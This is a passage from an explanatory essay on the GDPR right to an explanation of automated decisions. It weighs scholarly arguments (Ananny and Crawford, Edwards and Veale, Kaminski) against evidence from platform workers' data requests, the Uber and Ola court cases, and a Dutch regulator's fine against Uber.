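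Transparency also places a heavy burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. To choose between systems, they need equally good information about each one. Ananny and Crawford call the well-informed, rational and fully consenting participants in this imagined market a "persistent fiction". Their criticism is close to Edwards and Veale's argument. It fits privacy policies even better than explanations, because the FTC hoped that consumers would compare websites' practices.

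People can also see inside a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford cite education research in which children learn about complex systems by building and altering them. The designers of some construction kits hide certain mechanisms so that children can experiment with others. By the same reasoning, the applicant might learn more by adjusting her rent or income on a screen and watching the estimate change than by reading a full description of the model. Edwards and Veale also favoured explanations that people can explore, and Huang and Grote's proposal for repeated questions would be a modest version of this.

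Some systems are hard to understand even for the people who built them. When Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but could not precisely locate the problem. Systems also change over time, so an explanation that was accurate last year may be wrong now.

Ananny and Crawford's other points are mostly about how organisations disclose information and what effects this has. Openness can expose vulnerable people to harm, and an organisation can bury an important record under thousands of trivial ones. Professionals may protect their expertise by controlling what outsiders see. Ananny and Crawford found little evidence that transparency builds trust, and warned against treating complete secrecy and complete openness as the only options. These points are weaker objections to a private explanation given to one applicant. Telling her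 why the bank refused her exposes no one else, and the CJEU requires a concise answer, so the bank is not allowed to overwhelm her with documents.

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across an algorithmic system rather than inside it. They treat the system as a combination of code, data, people, institutions and habits, any of which may be responsible for a bad result. For the loan, this would mean examining how the credit bureau corrects its files, who chose the 10 per cent limit, whether staff can override the model, and how often complaints succeed. Ananny and Crawford also suggest asking whether anyone should build a system at all if even people with a complete view of it can't account for its failures.

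Ananny and Crawford proposed a set of questions and left applying them to later work. Answering them would still require disclosure, and more of it than a single explanation provides. The bureau's error rates and the bank's record on complaints, for example, are not personal data about the applicant, so she could not normally get them through a request under Article 15.

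## What do defenders of explanation rights reply, and what has happened in practice?

Edwards and Veale wanted the law to rely less on people subject to automated decisions and more on companies, regulators and organisations with the time and expertise to examine a whole system. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, they looked elsewhere in the GDPR for tools and named the rights to erasure and data portability, privacy by design, impact assessments and certification. Their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, concentrates on the last three and adds outside bodies that could act for data subjects.

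The right to erasure lets people make a company delete their data in some circumstances, and the right to portability lets them take a copy to another company. Both could help someone leave a profiling system. But somebody has to claim these rights, and a person who never asks for an explanation may never ask for erasure either. The objection about time and expertise applies to these two rights as much as to explanations, but less to the other proposals.

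### Examining whole systems

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing. Europe's data protection authorities listed ten warning signs in draft guidance, any two of which would require an assessment. The bank in the loan example shows at least two, because its model scores people and makes automated decisions with significant effects. If the assessment shows a high risk that the bank can't reduce, the bank must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

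The bank could therefore correct a model that makes more mistakes about young borrowers before using it to refuse anyone. Edwards and Veale valued this timing because an explanation often comes too late for the person who receives it. They would rather the company had never used a faulty system.

Edwards and Veale acknowledged weaknesses in both impact assessments and certification. A controller doesn't have to publish its assessment. Early drafts of the GDPR required one wherever processing risked embedding discrimination, but the legislators moved that requirement to the recitals, much as they did with the right to an explanation. Certification is voluntary and had a poor record. Certifiers depend on their members' fees, so they hesitate to punish members. Edwards and Veale cited TrustE, an American privacy seal provider with a history of overlooking its members' major data breaches or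 imposing only light sanctions.

Edwards and Veale called the national data protection authorities "wildly underfunded" and short of technical staff, so the two hoped that civil society groups would do some of the regulators' work. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a person can authorise an organisation to complain or go to court for her, but she still has to notice a problem and find an organisation willing to help. Article 80(2) removes that burden by letting organisations act without anyone's authorisation, but only in member states that choose to adopt it.

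A watchdog would also need to see the models and the data. Edwards and Veale found no reported British case in which a court had ordered a party to disclose a decision-support system's source code to the other side. They suggested secure depositories for models, similar to the closed facilities where outside analysts work with confidential official statistics.

They wrote that a right to an explanation "may be a good place to start", but that further measures had to follow. They praised a 2016 French law that requires public authorities to explain, on request, decisions based on an algorithm, including, where appropriate, the weights applied to the person's own case. Unlike Article 22, this law also covers decisions in which the algorithm only assists an official. Its main drawback, in their view, was that it did not apply to companies.

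### Kaminski's reply

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, reviewed *Slave to the Algorithm* in August 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work. She called the article a must-read for American scholars. She agreed that the GDPR contains far more than Article 22, and that the lack of a true class action and the poor funding of regulators limit what it can achieve. She was surprised that Edwards and Veale had not discussed the right to rectification, which lets people correct errors in their data, such as the loan applicant's wrongly recorded missed payment.

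Kaminski's main criticism was that they dismissed individual transparency almost "offhand". Impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification all depend heavily on companies assessing themselves. Without some public oversight, she argued, companies may capture the system, or it may never receive feedback from civil society and independent experts. She also objected that explaining a decision to the person it affects has value even if the result stays the same, because it helps make the decision legitimate and respects that person's dignity. On this view, the bank owes the applicant its reasons even if its refusal was correct.

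Kaminski's legal argument for a right to an explanation begins with Article 22(3), which introduces its list of safeguards with the words "at least". So she thought the safeguards arguably included an explanation too. Unlike Wachter and colleagues, she read the binding text together with the recitals and the regulators' guidelines. The guidelines appeared to support her, because people need an explanation to contest a decision. The CJEU later reasoned the same way.

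In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) describes the right as one part of a larger system of algorithmic accountability, which she says the dispute over explanations had "obscured". In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) examines how the system's two parts, individual rights and what she calls collaborative governance, fit together. In collaborative governance, regulators and companies work out and apply the rules together. She argues that individual rights can help make this arrangement legitimate where the public and other affected groups have no way to hold it to account.

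In the loan example, the two parts could support each other. The bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, and she complains that she never missed one. After several similar complaints, the regulator asks the bank for its impact assessment and finds that nobody checked the credit bureau's error rate. The regulator might not have known where to look without the complaints, and the applicant could not have obtained the assessment herself. If one of the five successful challengers among the 1,000 applicants makes the bank correct its model, the other applicants benefit too.

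This depends on somebody being able to recognise a bad answer. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience". A single applicant can seldom fill that role, but a trade union that has read fifty replies from the same company may be able to.

Kaminski and her opponents therefore agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both wanted regulators and outside groups to examine whole systems. They disagreed about how much individual requests for explanations would contribute, which is partly an empirical question.

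### Who asks, and what they receive

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from people who drive and deliver for online platforms. *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer, 2025) compares a project's work in five countries to help these workers request their data. Researchers held workshops, often with trade unions, and handed out templates for requests under Articles 15, 20 and 22. The templates also included questions about whether the platform made automated decisions about the worker and, if so, by what logic.

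| Country | Requests sent | Datasets that reached the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | at least 16 | 10 |
| Belgium | 9 | 9 |
| France | no total given | 75 |
| Poland | 12 | 9 |
| Spain | 35 | 10 |

The gaps in the table are not all refusals, because workers could keep their data to themselves. In Austria and Belgium, the researchers found no request that a platform had refused or ignored. In Spain, by contrast, platforms answered only ten requests. (The report puts the Spanish total at 35 in one place and 32 in another.)

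Many workers never made a request. Some did not know they had the right, and others saw no use for the data. In all five countries, researchers met workers who feared that a platform would punish them by blocking their account or sending them less work. One French driver thought his work had dropped off just after his request, but no team found direct evidence of retaliation. The fear alone may still deter people who depend on the income. An identity check is also a serious risk for riders without work permits who use someone else's account.

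The procedure discouraged other workers. Some Spanish workers had only a phone and little time, so the researchers sent the requests for them by certified mail. In France, platforms rejected some requests because they could not verify the worker's identity or suspected that a third party was involved. One Belgian worker missed the download link before it expired.

Workers who did receive their data often could not open or understand the files. Some platforms sent tables as PDFs hundreds of pages long. Another used JSON, a format designed for software. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) considers data in this form of little practical value to an average consumer. Many replies looked incomplete, and some Austrian workers received more data only after complaining to the data protection authority. Several companies ignored the question about automated decisions, and several others replied that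 Article 22 did not apply to them.

Large online services seem to handle ordinary access requests better. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares replies from 2018 and 2023 and finds the process satisfactory for nearly all the services it covers. But the amount of data varied greatly, and the replies were too vague for the researchers to match them with the companies' privacy policies.

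This mostly supports Edwards and Veale. The workers who succeeded tended to be patient, comfortable with formal language and protected, for example by a seat on a works council or by having already left the job. Many also had help from researchers or a union. But Edwards and Veale were too pessimistic in thinking that mainly journalists and insiders could use access requests effectively. Workers whose accounts a platform had blocked were often keen to make requests, and in Belgium they made up most of those interested. A French driver whom a platform had disconnected for 22 months got his account back after a trade unionist helped him request his data. French unions have since adopted such requests as a strategy.

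The participants were volunteers whom the researchers had recruited and helped, so their numbers can't show how often workers in general, let alone bank customers, ask for their data. Nobody seems to have published how many people in the EU request an explanation of an automated decision each year.

### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

There is even less evidence about what people do with a good explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants took the role of people affected by AI-assisted decisions and read explanations of those decisions. Only three expressed explicit distrust. But the researchers assumed that the explanations were accurate. They also measured how understandable participants found the explanations, which may differ from how well they understood the decisions. The study therefore does not show whether participants would have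 noticed a mistake, and a plausible explanation could even make them less likely to look for one.

Giving explanations to decision-makers had a more encouraging result in one experiment. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked Americans without expert training to decide on parole with the help of an AI risk assessment. Those who also saw a visual explanation of whether the AI discriminated in denying parole made less biased decisions and performed better. The experiment covered one kind of decision and one kind of unfairness, and trained parole officials might react differently.

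The participants in the parole experiment could depart from the AI's advice and had information about how it treated groups, while the loan applicant has neither that power nor that information. The result suggests that explanations could be more useful to a loan officer or a regulator, but it provides little evidence about whether she could use one to overturn her refusal. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give people a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions about themselves, vary the explanation, and count how many found the errors and won a challenge.

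### The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, have pursued explanation rights further than most people could. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British trade union, backed their lawsuits in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In one case, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings.

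According to Mostowy (2022), the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 11 March 2021 that Article 15, read in view of Article 22, required Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims against both companies. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court ordered them to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The drivers thus won orders for more than general descriptions two years before the CJEU confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

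Four other Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber maintained that people had been involved in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. The company had not heard their side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The ruling treats human involvement as something the company has to prove, so it also matters to anyone whose bank claims that a loan officer checked the score.

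Kaminski could cite these cases as proof that a few people can use individual rights to expose systems that affect many others. Edwards and Veale could reply that it took a union to persist with the claims. Both would be right, since the union could not have brought the claims without the drivers' individual rights. Still, the drivers needed two rounds of litigation, and CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet lasted even longer. Such a ruling can make the next case easier, though. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the CJEU's judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

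In a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki describes, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec examined how the legal changes in the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have affected four workplace disputes, including the Uber and Ola cases. All four had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. The researchers concluded that workers would find it harder to get the same results. An employer could, for example, resist an access request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The study shows how access requests contributed to some victories, but not how often such requests succeed, because the researchers chose only successful cases.

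### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions is the Dutch data protection authority's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, which became public in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, posted the Dutch authority's summary on 8 October. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The decisions concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

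The authority says its investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, not with requests for explanations. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted the complaints to the French regulator, which passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. Individual access requests may have helped some drivers prepare their complaints, but neither regulator mentions any.

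The drivers' complaint had consequences well beyond their own accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020 and describes two earlier fines against Uber that followed from it. The first fine, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. One of the objections in the Dutch decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), was that Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English. The second fine, €290 million in July 2024, was over transfers of data outside the EU.

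This is close to what Edwards and Veale hoped for from Article 80. An organisation pooled complaints, and a regulator with the power to investigate examined the system as a whole. The drivers did not need to understand the software, since they knew they had lost their accounts. People who never see an advert or a job offer lack that advantage, which limits how far the case can serve as a model. The procedure was also slow, taking six years from complaint to fine, and Uber had stopped the practices by then.

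Uber disputes the decision. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the company argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also says that a human always takes part in permanent deactivations, which the authority denies. The fine is 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover, less than half the maximum.

Other workers may find it harder to bring such a complaint, because countries apply Article 80 differently. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a ten-country report by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, recommends making the whole article mandatory so that workers' representatives everywhere could act for them more easily. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.
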